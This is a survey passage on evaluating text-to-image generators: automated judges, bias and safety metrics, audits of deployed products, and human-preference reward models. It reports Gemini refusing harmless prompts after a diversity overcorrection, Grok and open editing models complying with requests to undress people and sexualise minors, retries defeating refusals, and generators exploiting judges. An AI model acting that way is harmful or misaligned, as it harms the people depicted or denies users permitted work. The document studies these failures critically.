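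Kamath's team scores images automatically with Soft-TIFA, which gives a vision-language model one question per atom and records the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of correct atoms. The team uses the geometric mean, which falls further when one probability is low, to estimate whether the image matches the whole prompt.

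If the model gives 0.05 to "red" and 0.95 to the other five atoms in the apple prompt, the arithmetic mean is 0.80 and the geometric mean is 0.58. A person would mark the whole prompt as failed because of the one clear mistake, but even the geometric mean gives the picture substantial credit. This probably contributes to the gap in Gemini's results, where the geometric mean was 44.6% and people accepted 31.0% of the pictures.

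On GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA separates correct pictures from incorrect ones better than VQAScore or TIFA. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA, all with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. VQAScore also beat TIFA in the tests by Lin and colleagues. Soft-TIFA probably does better partly because its questions come from the same templates as GenEval 2's prompts, so they cover every atom, while TIFA's language model can miss parts of a complex prompt. Soft-TIFA may lose that advantage on ordinary sentences like Winoground's captions, whose meaning depends on how the parts fit together.

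Replacing detectors with vision-language models doesn't prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each version distinguished good images from bad ones well for generators older than itself but less well for newer ones. Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less, although the researchers warn that larger changes in generators could affect it too. They also advise against using closed models such as GPT-4o as judges, because a company can change or withdraw its model, making the measurement impossible to repeat.

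A second judge can partly check the first one's scores. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) scores GenEval 2 pictures with both Qwen3-VL-8B and an independent model, InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. If training raises only one judge's score, the generator may have learned to exploit that judge. Two judges can still make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

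The human scores on GenEval 2 cover only half of the benchmark's pictures. The team used one annotator per picture, after a pilot in which all three annotators agreed 91% of the time. The scores also date from December 2025. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for frontier image generators, cites OpenAI's later GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-2.5, so 35.8% may not be the limit of current technology.

### Checking pictures against facts

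A picture of the Golden Gate Bridge under heavy snow can pass every question about whether it matches the prompt "Golden Gate Bridge in winter" and still be factually wrong. *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (2024) introduces I-HallA, a benchmark whose questions test whether a picture is factually correct. For the bridge, a suitable question would be about the amount of snow. The developers used GPT-4o to help build the benchmark from 200 factually correct pictures and 1,000 incorrect ones from five generators, and had people review the results.

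I-HallA has already become easier for strong generators. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) used it to test Gemini, GPT and Qwen image generators with and without retrieved reference material. Retrieval improved the scores, but the paper argues that the gain was limited because models such as GPT and Gemini had already learned most of the facts it tests. The paper's own benchmark, FIG-Eval, left more room for improvement. The researchers had an interest in showing that retrieval helps, but their explanation is consistent with the saturation seen with GenEval.

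*WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a generator can work out what a picture should show. Its 1,000 prompts cover 25 subdomains of cultural common sense, reasoning about space and time, and natural science. To take an invented example, the right picture for "an ice cube after an hour in the hot sun" shows a puddle, but an object detector would look for an ice cube and mark the picture wrong. Niu and colleagues tested 10 dedicated image generators and 10 models that handle both text and images, and found clear limitations in how they applied knowledge.

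A benchmark like this can lead researchers to credit the wrong component. If a language model rewrites the ice-cube prompt as "a small puddle on a sunny pavement", the image network can produce a correct picture without having learned that ice melts. The score then measures the whole system, which is what users care about, but it can't show whether training the image network has corrected a factual error. To find out, researchers have to compare results with and without the rewriting step.

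WISE also uses GPT-4o as its judge. A judge that lacks the relevant fact can accept a false picture or reject a true one, so the expected answers need separate checks. I-HallA's questions need them too, because if GPT-4o gets a fact wrong and a reviewer misses the error, it will count against correct pictures.

### Measuring the mixture of people

Lin and colleagues note that VQAScore does not measure bias. A bias benchmark generates many pictures from prompts such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", which do not specify a characteristic of the person. A classifier then sorts the people shown into categories, and a formula compares each category's share with a target.

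The choice of prompts affects the result. A list of mostly strongly stereotyped occupations will produce a worse average than a mixed list. If a language model rewrites prompts before generation, it may add a gender or ethnicity to some of them. The benchmark then measures the rewriter as well as the generator.

A common measure of diversity is normalised entropy. If p_i is the share of pictures in category i and there are K categories, then

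H = −Σ p_i · log(p_i) / log(K)

An even split gives 1, and H is 0 if everyone falls into one category. For 90% men and 10% women, with logarithms to base 2, log(K) equals 1 and

H = −0.9 · log₂(0.9) − 0.1 · log₂(0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47

The measure has some awkward properties:

- A 70/30 split still scores 0.88, so a high value can hide a considerable skew.
- A group that is 90% women also scores 0.47, because the formula ignores which category is larger.
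- If engineers are 90% men and nurses are 90% women, pooling equal numbers of their pictures gives a perfect 1. Researchers therefore need to calculate H for each occupation before averaging.
- Adding a third category that never appears lowers the score of a 90/10 split from 0.47 to 0.30.
- Small samples look less balanced than they should. A generator with an exactly even split scores about 0.92 on average if researchers generate only ten pictures per prompt.

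### Even shares or labour statistics

Normalised entropy treats equal shares as the ideal. Some researchers instead compare the pictures with labour statistics. Suppose women make up 10% of the engineers in a generator's pictures and hold 20% of engineering jobs in some country. The generator's figure is 40 percentage points below an equal share but only 10 points below the labour statistic.

The argument for an equal target is that the prompt gives no reason to prefer one gender. Labour statistics partly reflect past exclusion, and a generator that copies them will keep showing users mostly male engineers. The argument against is that an even split can misrepresent the world. If a newspaper uses generated pictures to illustrate today's engineering workforce, showing half the engineers as women would be a factual error by the definition used here.

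Labour statistics are also hard to use as targets. They vary by country and year, while a generator has users in many places. Their categories may not match the classifier's, and they provide no target for a prompt such as "a beautiful person". Equal shares are easier to specify for two genders than for ethnic groups, because each ethnic group's target depends on how many groups the researcher defines.

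The right target depends on what the pictures are for, so measurement alone can't determine it. Publishing the shares themselves lets readers apply either target. Comparing the generated images with the training data, as Seshadri and colleagues did, shows whether the generator has changed the mixture it learned from, which is a separate question.

### When the classifier miscounts people

*T2ISafety* (2025) compares the classifiers in several bias benchmarks. HEIM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models, relies on CLIP, while others use general vision-language models. These classifiers make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most when they differ between groups. If q is the share of women in the pictures, s is the share of women that the classifier labels as women, and f is the share of men that it labels as women, the measured share is

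m = q · s + (1 − q) · f

Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of women and men, and a classifier recognises 80% of the women and mislabels 2% of the men as women. The measured share of women is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 41%. If a developer uses this measurement as feedback and trains the generator until the classifier reports 50%, about 62% of the people in the images will be women, so the classifier's error becomes a real skew in the output.

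Researchers who know s and f can correct the estimate with q = (m − f) / (s − f). They have to measure these rates on generated pictures, since rates from photographs may not apply. The rates may also vary with skin tone, age, clothing or artistic style. If a hard hat makes a classifier more likely to label someone a man, the measured stereotype will be stronger than the one viewers would see.

A classifier that matched human labels perfectly would still measure only perceived identity. A generated person has no ancestry or gender identity, so the "true" share of women means the share that viewers would perceive as women, and viewers can disagree. A classifier with two gender categories must assign everyone to one of them, so a generator can get a perfect score of 1 without showing anyone outside those categories. Religion and many disabilities often have no visible sign, and a generator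 that shows them only through obvious symbols may do well on a count while producing stereotypes.

### Counting unsafe images

Benchmarks usually measure unsafe output as the share of images that a classifier flags. I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) supplies human-written prompts and scores the resulting images with a classifier based on CLIP. HEIM uses I2P for its toxicity test. *T2ISafety* covers toxicity, fairness and privacy, divided into 12 tasks and 44 categories, and scores images with a vision-language model trained for the task. *T2ISafety* argues that earlier benchmarks omit privacy and treat toxicity too coarsely. Finer categories are useful because policies differ, and the share of flagged images alone can't distinguish a medical drawing that a policy allows from graphic violence that it forbids.

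False alarms can make a benchmark understate progress. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 2% of a generator's pictures are unsafe, the classifier flags 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7%, of all its pictures. If training halves the unsafe share to 1%, the flagged share falls only to 5.85%, a drop of about 13%.

Even if only a small share of pictures are unsafe, a user who generates many can have a high risk of seeing one. If 5% of the pictures for some type of prompt are unsafe, someone who generates 20 independent pictures has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. Benchmarks that report only the average don't show this risk, or whether the unsafe pictures come from a few prompts or from many.

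A generator can also lower its share of flagged images by refusing prompts. One that returns a blank picture for every prompt scores 0%, the best possible result, so developers need to test harmless prompts as well, including ones about medicine, art and the human body. Drift may affect safety classifiers as it affected GenEval, since several build on CLIP. A classifier that misses unsafe content in a new visual style will make a newer generator look safer than it is.

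## Audits and incidents involving deployed generators

The public mostly uses generators inside products, where a company may rewrite prompts and block some of the resulting pictures. Outside researchers audit these products by sending them test requests or by sampling pictures users have made. Either method can show that a fault reaches users, but it is much harder to tell from outside which part of the product caused it.

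### The first audits

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tested DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion on 146 occupations. To avoid labelling the gender or ethnicity of people who don't exist, they generated reference portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, sorted these into clusters by visual similarity, and checked which clusters the portraits for each occupation resembled. The results for all three systems correlated with American labour statistics, but all three under-represented marginalised groups to some extent. One weakness is that the reference portraits come from the same generators, so if a generator draws members of some group only in traditional dress, the method may not recognise a member of that group in a business suit.

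Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, found stereotypes in images generated from ordinary prompts about traits, occupations and household objects. Asking for the opposite of a stereotype did not reliably avoid it, even in DALL-E, which had its own safeguards. When the researchers asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, DALL-E showed a visibly disabled woman apparently watching someone else lead. This example shows that the fault occurs but not how often. Developers have since replaced all of these generators, so neither audit measures the bias of current products.

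### Gemini's overcorrection

Google tried to prevent this kind of skew in its Gemini app and caused a different error. In February 2024 it launched a feature that could generate pictures of people. It switched that ability off about three weeks later, after The New York Times reported that Gemini was putting people of colour in Nazi-era German uniforms.

Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature so that a request for football players, for example, would show people of various ethnicities. The tuning did not account for prompts where such a range is plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model also became more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan gave no figures for how often either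 fault occurred.

A correction for social bias had therefore produced factual errors. A benchmark made up only of open prompts such as "a soldier" would not have revealed these errors, because an even mixture of people gets a perfect diversity score on such prompts but is false for "a German soldier in 1943". Testing such a correction requires both prompts that determine a person's identity and prompts that leave it open.

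Raghavan did not specify whether "tuning" meant changing the generator's parameters, rewriting users' prompts or both. Google's account doesn't establish that training caused the problem, although some people take the episode as a warning about training generators for diversity.

### Faces edited to fit a label

By 2025 the main products could also edit a picture the user supplied. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) lists this among the abilities of the company's new image generator. Editing carries greater risk because the person in the picture may be real.

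In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. For ethical reasons they used computer-generated faces, 1,002 in all, drawn equally from three public collections. They made eight requests for every face, one for each combination of Hispanic, Black, White or Asian with gay or straight, asking for the person to look that way. They told the models not to add other people, flags or symbols, because in a pilot the models had added romantic partners and rainbow pins.

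The researchers counted a request as refused only after five tries. Gemini refused five of its 8,016 requests, while GPT refused about 24%. GPT refused "gay" edits more often than "straight" ones, and sometimes refused a request on one try and carried it out on another. Inconsistent refusals give limited protection because a user can ask again. If a model refuses a request 75% of the time, independently on each try, a user who tries five times has a 76% chance of getting the picture.

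The same models depicted sexual orientation in the images they generated, but would not guess it from a person's face. On a subset of 150 faces, both consistently declined to say whether the person was gay or straight. When the researchers showed them two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, both refused more than 90% of the time.

A model could accept a request to make someone "look gay" and return a picture no different from its "straight" version. To check for this, the researchers trained an image classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart. If the sets did not differ, the classifier would be right about half the time. As a control, they also split each set in two and trained a classifier to tell the halves apart. The table gives accuracy for two types of classifier and includes Alibaba's open model Qwen, which refused no requests.

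| Pictures compared | Gemini | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Straight" and "straight" | 50–52% | 51% | 48–51% |
| "Gay" and "gay" | 50–53% | 50–52% | 51% |
| "Straight" and "gay" | 83–84% | 87–88% | 84–90% |

The backgrounds don't explain the difference, since accuracy was still 85% when the researchers cropped the pictures to the face. Expression explains some of it, as accuracy fell to 72% among faces with a fairly neutral mouth.

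A classifier can detect a consistent difference that people would not recognise as a stereotype. The researchers chose not to ask people to judge who looked gay, so their evidence for stereotyping is indirect. They gave the edited pictures to GPT and Gemini, without the labels, and asked for a sketch of each person as a character in a novel. Jobs in fashion and theatre were more common in the sketches for "gay" edits, and sports such as soccer were more common in those for "straight" edits. The pictures must have caused the difference, but human viewers might not link them to fashion as the vision-language models did.

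The team then asked for images of people with and without a criminal record. At first, the models often added police placards and mugshot backgrounds, so the researchers forbade these. GPT and Gemini still complied with over 97% of the requests. When the prompt was about a character in a thriller, the classifier separated "criminal" from "innocent" faces 87% of the time for GPT, 71% for Gemini and 61% for Qwen. These figures are less precise than those for sexual orientation, with margins of error of about 8 to 12 points.

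None of this strictly counts as social bias, because the prompts asked for the attribute, and arguably for the stereotype. The study shows what the models will do on request. In *AI models alter faces*, KhudaBukhsh acknowledges that the source of the stereotypes is unclear. They could come from the training pictures, from feedback or from both.

### Counting Grok's sexualised pictures

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X where users can ask for pictures. In late December 2025, X let users edit any posted picture through Grok with one click. Many used this feature to undress people in photographs.

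The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates how many such pictures appeared in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. The organisation, which studies online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million pictures that Grok had posted. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Each picture in the sample stands for about 231 on X, so the estimated total is

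12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million

The sample contained 101 sexualised pictures of children, from which the same calculation gives an estimate of about 23,000. Researchers reviewed pictures by hand to confirm that the person was clearly under 18.

With a sample this large, chance adds little uncertainty to the main estimate, only about 30,000 pictures either way. The estimate for children rests on far fewer cases, and chance alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000. The classifier is a larger source of uncertainty. The organisation reports its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%, which combines two rates: precision, the share of flagged pictures that are truly sexualised, and recall, the share of sexualised pictures that the tool flags. The true share is

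true share = flagged share × precision / recall

An F1 score of 95% could mean perfect recall with about 90% precision, or perfect precision with about 90% recall. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 59% to 72%, so "about 3 million" is a better summary than the published 3,002,712.

The definition covers photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids, so a picture of an invented person in a swimsuit counts the same as a real person's photograph altered to undress them. The researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not tell how many pictures showed real people who had not consented.

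Other investigators made their own counts of Grok's images. For the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, counted people in minimal clothing.

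| Source | Pictures analysed | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised photorealistic people, including anyone in swimwear | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41% |

These figures are closer than they seem. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women, so about 43% of its pictures showed women in minimal clothing, close to the newspaper's 41%. It also reports that 2% of the pictures showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, compared with the 0.5% found by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. But AI Forensics included pictures that were not sexualised and used Google's Gemini to judge age.

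These shares depend on what users asked for, so none of them is an error rate for Grok's generator. Conger and colleagues reported that after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Most of the additional users may have come for this kind of picture. A benchmark with a fixed list of prompts avoids that problem, but it can't measure how many people a product harms.

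X limited picture requests to Grok to paying users on 8 or 9 January, which sharply reduced the number of pictures. It then blocked requests to show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis after that but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website continued to make sexual pictures in private. Counting only the pictures on X would have shown a large improvement even if the generator had not changed.

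### Open image-editing models

Developers of open models publish the parameters, so anyone can run the models without the developer's filters. Many of these models are available on Hugging Face, which also hosts Spaces, demonstrations that let visitors try a model in a browser. For the AI Forensics report *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the nine models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant for image editing on 25 June 2026. They gave each model a computer-generated picture of a person and one plainly worded request to show that person topless, and seven of the nine complied.

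That result is strong evidence that digitally undressing someone takes no special skill. But nine popular models are a small, non-random sample, so the result is weak evidence about open models as a group. One request per model is also too few to estimate how often each model complies.

The researchers also had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce pictures or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. To see what people ask for, the team set up its own editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week it collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person shown, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

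Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. That claim is too strong, because their Spaces were not a random sample, and people turned away by other services may have been especially likely to try a new one.

From 2 December 2026, the European Union will ban AI systems designed to make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament approved the ban on 16 June as part of a package of changes to the AI Act, and the package entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

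### The safeguards that developers describe

Developers publish system cards or model cards, which describe how they tested a model and what safeguards they added. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the product's safety system is built on the same foundations as that of ChatGPT Images 2.0. The 2.0 card describes a monitor that checks all text and pictures going into the generation tool, blocks generation if any of them breaks OpenAI's policy, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's index of these cards, *Deployment safety*, also lists one for a later version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

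OpenAI has also changed how it evaluates safety. It used to check mainly whether content matched a category in a list of harms, but now puts more weight on the risk that a harmful picture is actually produced. The newer approach probably comes closer to what users experience, but it makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare, even for the same generator.

*Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the model card for the Google DeepMind model also known as Nano Banana 2, describes internal evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad output. It lists confusion between left and right and limited factual knowledge among the model's weaknesses. On the product page, Google DeepMind adds that it filters and labels training data and tests for child safety and representation. An outsider can't interpret a representation score without knowing its target. Google also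 embeds an invisible watermark, SynthID, in every picture, which helps people recognise a harmful picture as AI-generated but doesn't stop the model from producing it.

In October 2026, researchers at the security company White Circle found that some newer image models from OpenAI and Google were easier to misuse than their predecessors, according to EURweb.

### Why audits can't isolate feedback training

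An audit of a deployed generator measures only the combined effect of several stages. The developer chooses and filters the training pictures, trains the generator, and may train it further on feedback. When a user submits a prompt, the product may reject it, rewrite it or block the resulting picture.

For unsafe pictures, the last few stages can be written as a product. Let a be the share of prohibited requests that pass the input check, g the share of those for which the generator draws a prohibited picture, and b the share of those pictures that the output check misses. Then

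share of prohibited requests that succeed = a · g · b

With a = 0.2, g = 0.5 and b = 0.1, 1% of prohibited requests succeed. Halving g through feedback training lowers the figure to 0.5%, but so does halving b with a better output filter, which leaves the generator unchanged. An auditor who sees only the drop from 1% to 0.5% cannot tell which change the developer made.

Prompt rewriting creates the same difficulty for social bias. Suppose a generator shows women in 10% of its pictures of engineers, and a language model adds the word "woman" to 44% of the prompts before generation. If the generator follows the added word, women appear in 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.1, or about 50%, of the pictures. The product looks balanced, but the generator is just as skewed, and the skew will return wherever someone uses it without the rewriter.

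The face-editing study shows that a generator's behaviour can depend on how people access it. On 16 March 2026, Datta and colleagues found that the web version of GPT would not make the edits, while the web version of Gemini still did. As late as August, an informal repeat of some of their original requests gave much the same results as the main experiment. Training may differ between versions, or the website may have an extra filter. The researchers expect companies to fix faults once someone publicises them, and such a fix can hide a tendency that remains in the generator.

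It is also hard to tell whether feedback training caused a bad result. When seven open models undress a person in an image on request, the cause might be explicit training pictures, a lack of safety training, or feedback that rewarded models for following instructions closely. A generator might also have complied more often before its feedback training.

To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to run the generator from just before feedback training and the one from just after on the same prompts and seeds, with the same filters or none, so that only the feedback differs. Outsiders can do this with an open model if the developer releases both versions, but usually only the company can do it for a closed product.

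## Human judgements of images and the reward models trained on them

Reward models learn from people's judgements of pictures, so their scores depend on who those people were and what researchers asked them. Most of these judgements come from a few public datasets, and the older ones are still used. For example, *FestDPO* (2026), a method for training generators that need only a few steps, uses the second version of Pick-a-Pic, a 2023 dataset of 851,293 pairs of pictures.

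### Hired raters and volunteers

For *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues hired raters through an annotation company. They took 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' prompts, with four to nine pictures for each. Raters scored each picture from 1 to 7 for fit to the prompt, fidelity and overall quality. Fidelity meant that objects had their proper form, so a unicorn with two horns lost marks. Raters also ticked boxes for faults such as malformed bodies, violence and sexual content.

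The rater then ranked the pictures by dragging them into five slots, with at most two in each. Nine pictures can be paired in 36 ways, and the slots force at least four ties, so one ranking of nine pictures yields up to 32 comparisons. After two months the team had 136,892 comparisons for 8,878 prompts.

When one image was better drawn and another matched the prompt better, the annotation guide instructed raters to put fidelity to the prompt and harmlessness first in most cases. A reward model trained on these rankings therefore learns the guide's priorities as well as the raters' taste.

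Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, relied on volunteers recruited through social media. Users of their web application typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chose again. The team collected 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users, who had to sign in with a Gmail or Discord account. The version used for the experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users, whose identifiers are anonymised.

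Pick-a-Pic's users knew what they wanted from their own prompts, whereas a hired rater has to guess. But a user may reject a picture for an extra finger, a wrong colour or dull lighting, and the recorded choice doesn't show which. Some prompts also appear far too often. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples have a prompt that occurs more than 50 times, although such prompts make up only 4.7% of the distinct ones.

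Wu's team had already built one dataset from 25,000 choices by Discord users. For the second, HPD v2, they employed 57 contractors, 50 to rank pictures and seven to check the work. The contractors ranked pictures from nine generators, and some real photographs, by preference. The instructions allowed them to weigh fit to the prompt against visual appeal. One contractor ranked each of 107,515 training sets of four pictures, which gives six pairs per set, or 645,090 comparisons. Ten contractors ranked each of 400 larger test sets, which adds 153,000. (The paper's abstract mentions 433,760 pairs of images, but that is the number of images.)

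The prompts were also a problem. About 15% of those in DiffusionDB name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mention the art website ArtStation. A generator can't use these words if they weren't in its training data, so Wu's team used ChatGPT to rewrite the prompts as plain sentences. The rewritten prompts allow a fairer comparison but are less like what people type.

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) extended the collection to 1.17 million comparisons and 1.08 million images. Their dataset, HPDv3, adds newer generators, choices by users of the commercial generator Midjourney, and 57,759 photographs. They selected the photographs using an automated aesthetic score, so that score partly determined which images represent the top of the quality range. Except for the Midjourney choices, 9 to 19 raters judged each pair on aesthetics, fit to the prompt and overall coherence.

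All these datasets ultimately record a choice or a ranking. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) asked 27 trained raters to mark the flawed areas of each picture and the words of the prompt it misrepresented.

### How far people agree

| Dataset | Who judged | Size | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, Xu and colleagues | Hired raters, one per prompt | 136,892 comparisons | 65% between two raters |
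| Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues | Web users, on their own prompts | 583,747 training examples | No figure between users; outsiders scored 68% at predicting a user's choice |
| HPD v2, Wu and colleagues | 57 contractors | 798,090 comparisons | 62% to 93%, depending on the generators compared |
| HPDv3, Ma and colleagues | Screened raters, 9 to 19 per pair, and Midjourney users | 1.17 million comparisons | 76.5% on average |
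| RichHF-18K, Liang and colleagues | 27 trained raters, three per picture | About 18,000 pictures | All three scores within one point, on a five-point scale, for about 85% of pictures |

Agreement of 65% is modest, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If a share p of raters prefers picture A, two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If every pair is equally contested, 65% agreement corresponds to a split of about 78 to 22.

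Raters agree more often on some pairs of images than on others. In HPD v2, they agreed on 65% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, two similar generators, and on 93% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE. Agreement therefore depends as much on the images as on the raters. Ma's team attributes the higher agreement in HPDv3 to better annotation, but that dataset also mixes images from old and new generators with selected photographs, so it may contain more easy pairs. Ma's team reports 59.9% agreement for HPD v2, which is lower than Wu's team reports for any pair of generators, so the two papers must calculate agreement differently.

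Entry tests also raise agreement among raters. To work on HPDv3, a rater had to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone who agrees with the artists 80% of the time has a 63% chance of passing, compared with 12% for someone who agrees 65% of the time. Xu's team likewise turned away applicants who agreed too little with the researchers and the other raters. Because these tests select for agreement, the agreement rate among the people hired doesn't measure how much the public would agree.

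Friends and colleagues of the researchers tried to guess the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users and scored 68.0%. This is a small improvement on random guessing, which scored 56.8% under the same rules (a guess earns half a point when only the guess or the user's answer is a tie). Kirstain's team points out that the guessers did not know what the user had in mind.

### From a choice to a number

A reward model has an encoder for the picture, an encoder for the prompt and a final stage that produces one number. PickScore, the model that Kirstain's team trained on Pick-a-Pic, has the simplest final stage:

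score = T · (E_text(prompt) · E_image(picture))

The two encoders come from CLIP. The inner product multiplies the two lists of numbers they produce entry by entry and adds the results. T is a learned scaling factor. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, and a tie counts as a 50% chance for each picture. The team gave less weight to examples with common prompts to limit the effect of repetition. Training took less than an hour on eight processors.

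CLIP encodes the picture and the prompt separately. ImageReward's model starts from BLIP, another model of pictures and text, and uses cross-attention. The words of the prompt can therefore influence how the model processes the picture before a small network computes the score. The model began to memorise its training examples quickly, and Xu's team got the best results after freezing 70% of its layers.

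A reward model trained on people's choices between images rewards whatever made people choose them. Kirstain's team noticed that PickScore often selected more attractive pictures than CLIP did, though these sometimes matched the prompt less closely. A developer who trains a generator on such a score may get prettier pictures that follow the prompt less accurately.

### Newer reward models

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward models based on CLIP or its relatives, those based on vision-language models, and those based on diffusion models. Vision-language models have become the main source of rewards. Developers usually replace the part of the model that writes text with one that outputs a number, although some reward models still write out their reasoning before they score.

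HPSv3, the reward model that Ma's team trained on HPDv3, is built on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL. Instead of a single score, it gives each picture a mean score μ and an uncertainty σ. The probability that people prefer picture A is then the average of the Bradley-Terry formula over all the scores the two pictures might have:

P(A preferred to B) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), with r_A ~ N(μ_A, σ_A) and r_B ~ N(μ_B, σ_B)

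Suppose A's mean score is 2 points higher than B's. Without uncertainty, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 88%. If the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2, the probability falls to about 77%. If the recorded choice is B, the training loss is about 1.5 with this uncertainty and 2.1 without it. A label that may be a rater's mistake therefore affects the model less, provided the model has learned to be uncertain about such pairs.

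The third group uses the generator's own internal features. A network that can draw a plausible hand must represent something about hands, and a reward model may be able to read it. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, built one from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a generator whose image network has about 8 billion parameters and 38 layers:

1. The generator's encoder compresses the picture into the small grid on which the generator normally works.
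2. The program mixes in a trace of noise, 0.5% noise to 99.5% picture, because the network never trained on perfectly clean grids.
3. The network processes the grid together with the prompt. The program reads the internal features at four layers in the middle and later parts of the network and averages each set over the whole picture.
4. A small network turns the four averages into one score.

Yang's team trained the model on the same mixture of data as HPSv3. Even with the generator's network frozen, the small final network could predict preferences to a useful degree, so the generator's network already contained some of the relevant information before any human feedback. When a generator built on the same encoder is being trained, it can pass its finished grid straight to the reward model without first turning it into pixels, which made scoring 1.65 times as fast as with HPSv3.

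Liu's team went further and trained a reward model on noisy pictures. Heavy noise hides the details that people judged, so the model should be less sure of their choice. With scores r_A and r_B, the formula is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(2s²)), where s² = 2σ(t)² + 0.01

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ(t) is the noise level. For a score gap of 0.2, the probability is 92% on clean pictures but 58% at a noise level of 0.5. The model can score a finished picture by making several versions with different amounts of noise and combining what it extracts from each.

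So far, the evidence on malformed drawing goes against the concern that a reward model built from a generator may miss the generator's own faults. Yang's team trained generators with DiT-Reward, which is built from a generator, and with HPSv3. Two outside vision-language models rated the DiT-Reward pictures as more realistic and the HPSv3 pictures as slightly closer to the prompt. Both reward models had learned from the same human choices, so the difference must come from how the researchers built and trained them.

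### Predicting where a picture is wrong

Liang's raters clicked on faulty spots in pictures from Pick-a-Pic, and each click covered a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height. They marked distorted, missing or extra body parts, distorted objects, garbled lettering and excessive blur as malformed drawing, unless the prompt asked for them. When a picture did not match its prompt, raters also clicked on the words it got wrong. They clicked on both the word and the object if the colour was wrong, but only on the word if the object was missing, because there was nothing in the picture to mark.

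The raters then scored plausibility, fit to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality from 1 to 5. The team averaged the three raters' scores and marked regions, and took a majority vote on the words. The work took about 3,000 hours, or about three minutes per rater per picture.

Liang's team reported that only about 10% of the pictures from the generators of 2023 were free of malformed drawing. That standard was strict, however, and the raters tended to mark more faces and hands than necessary.

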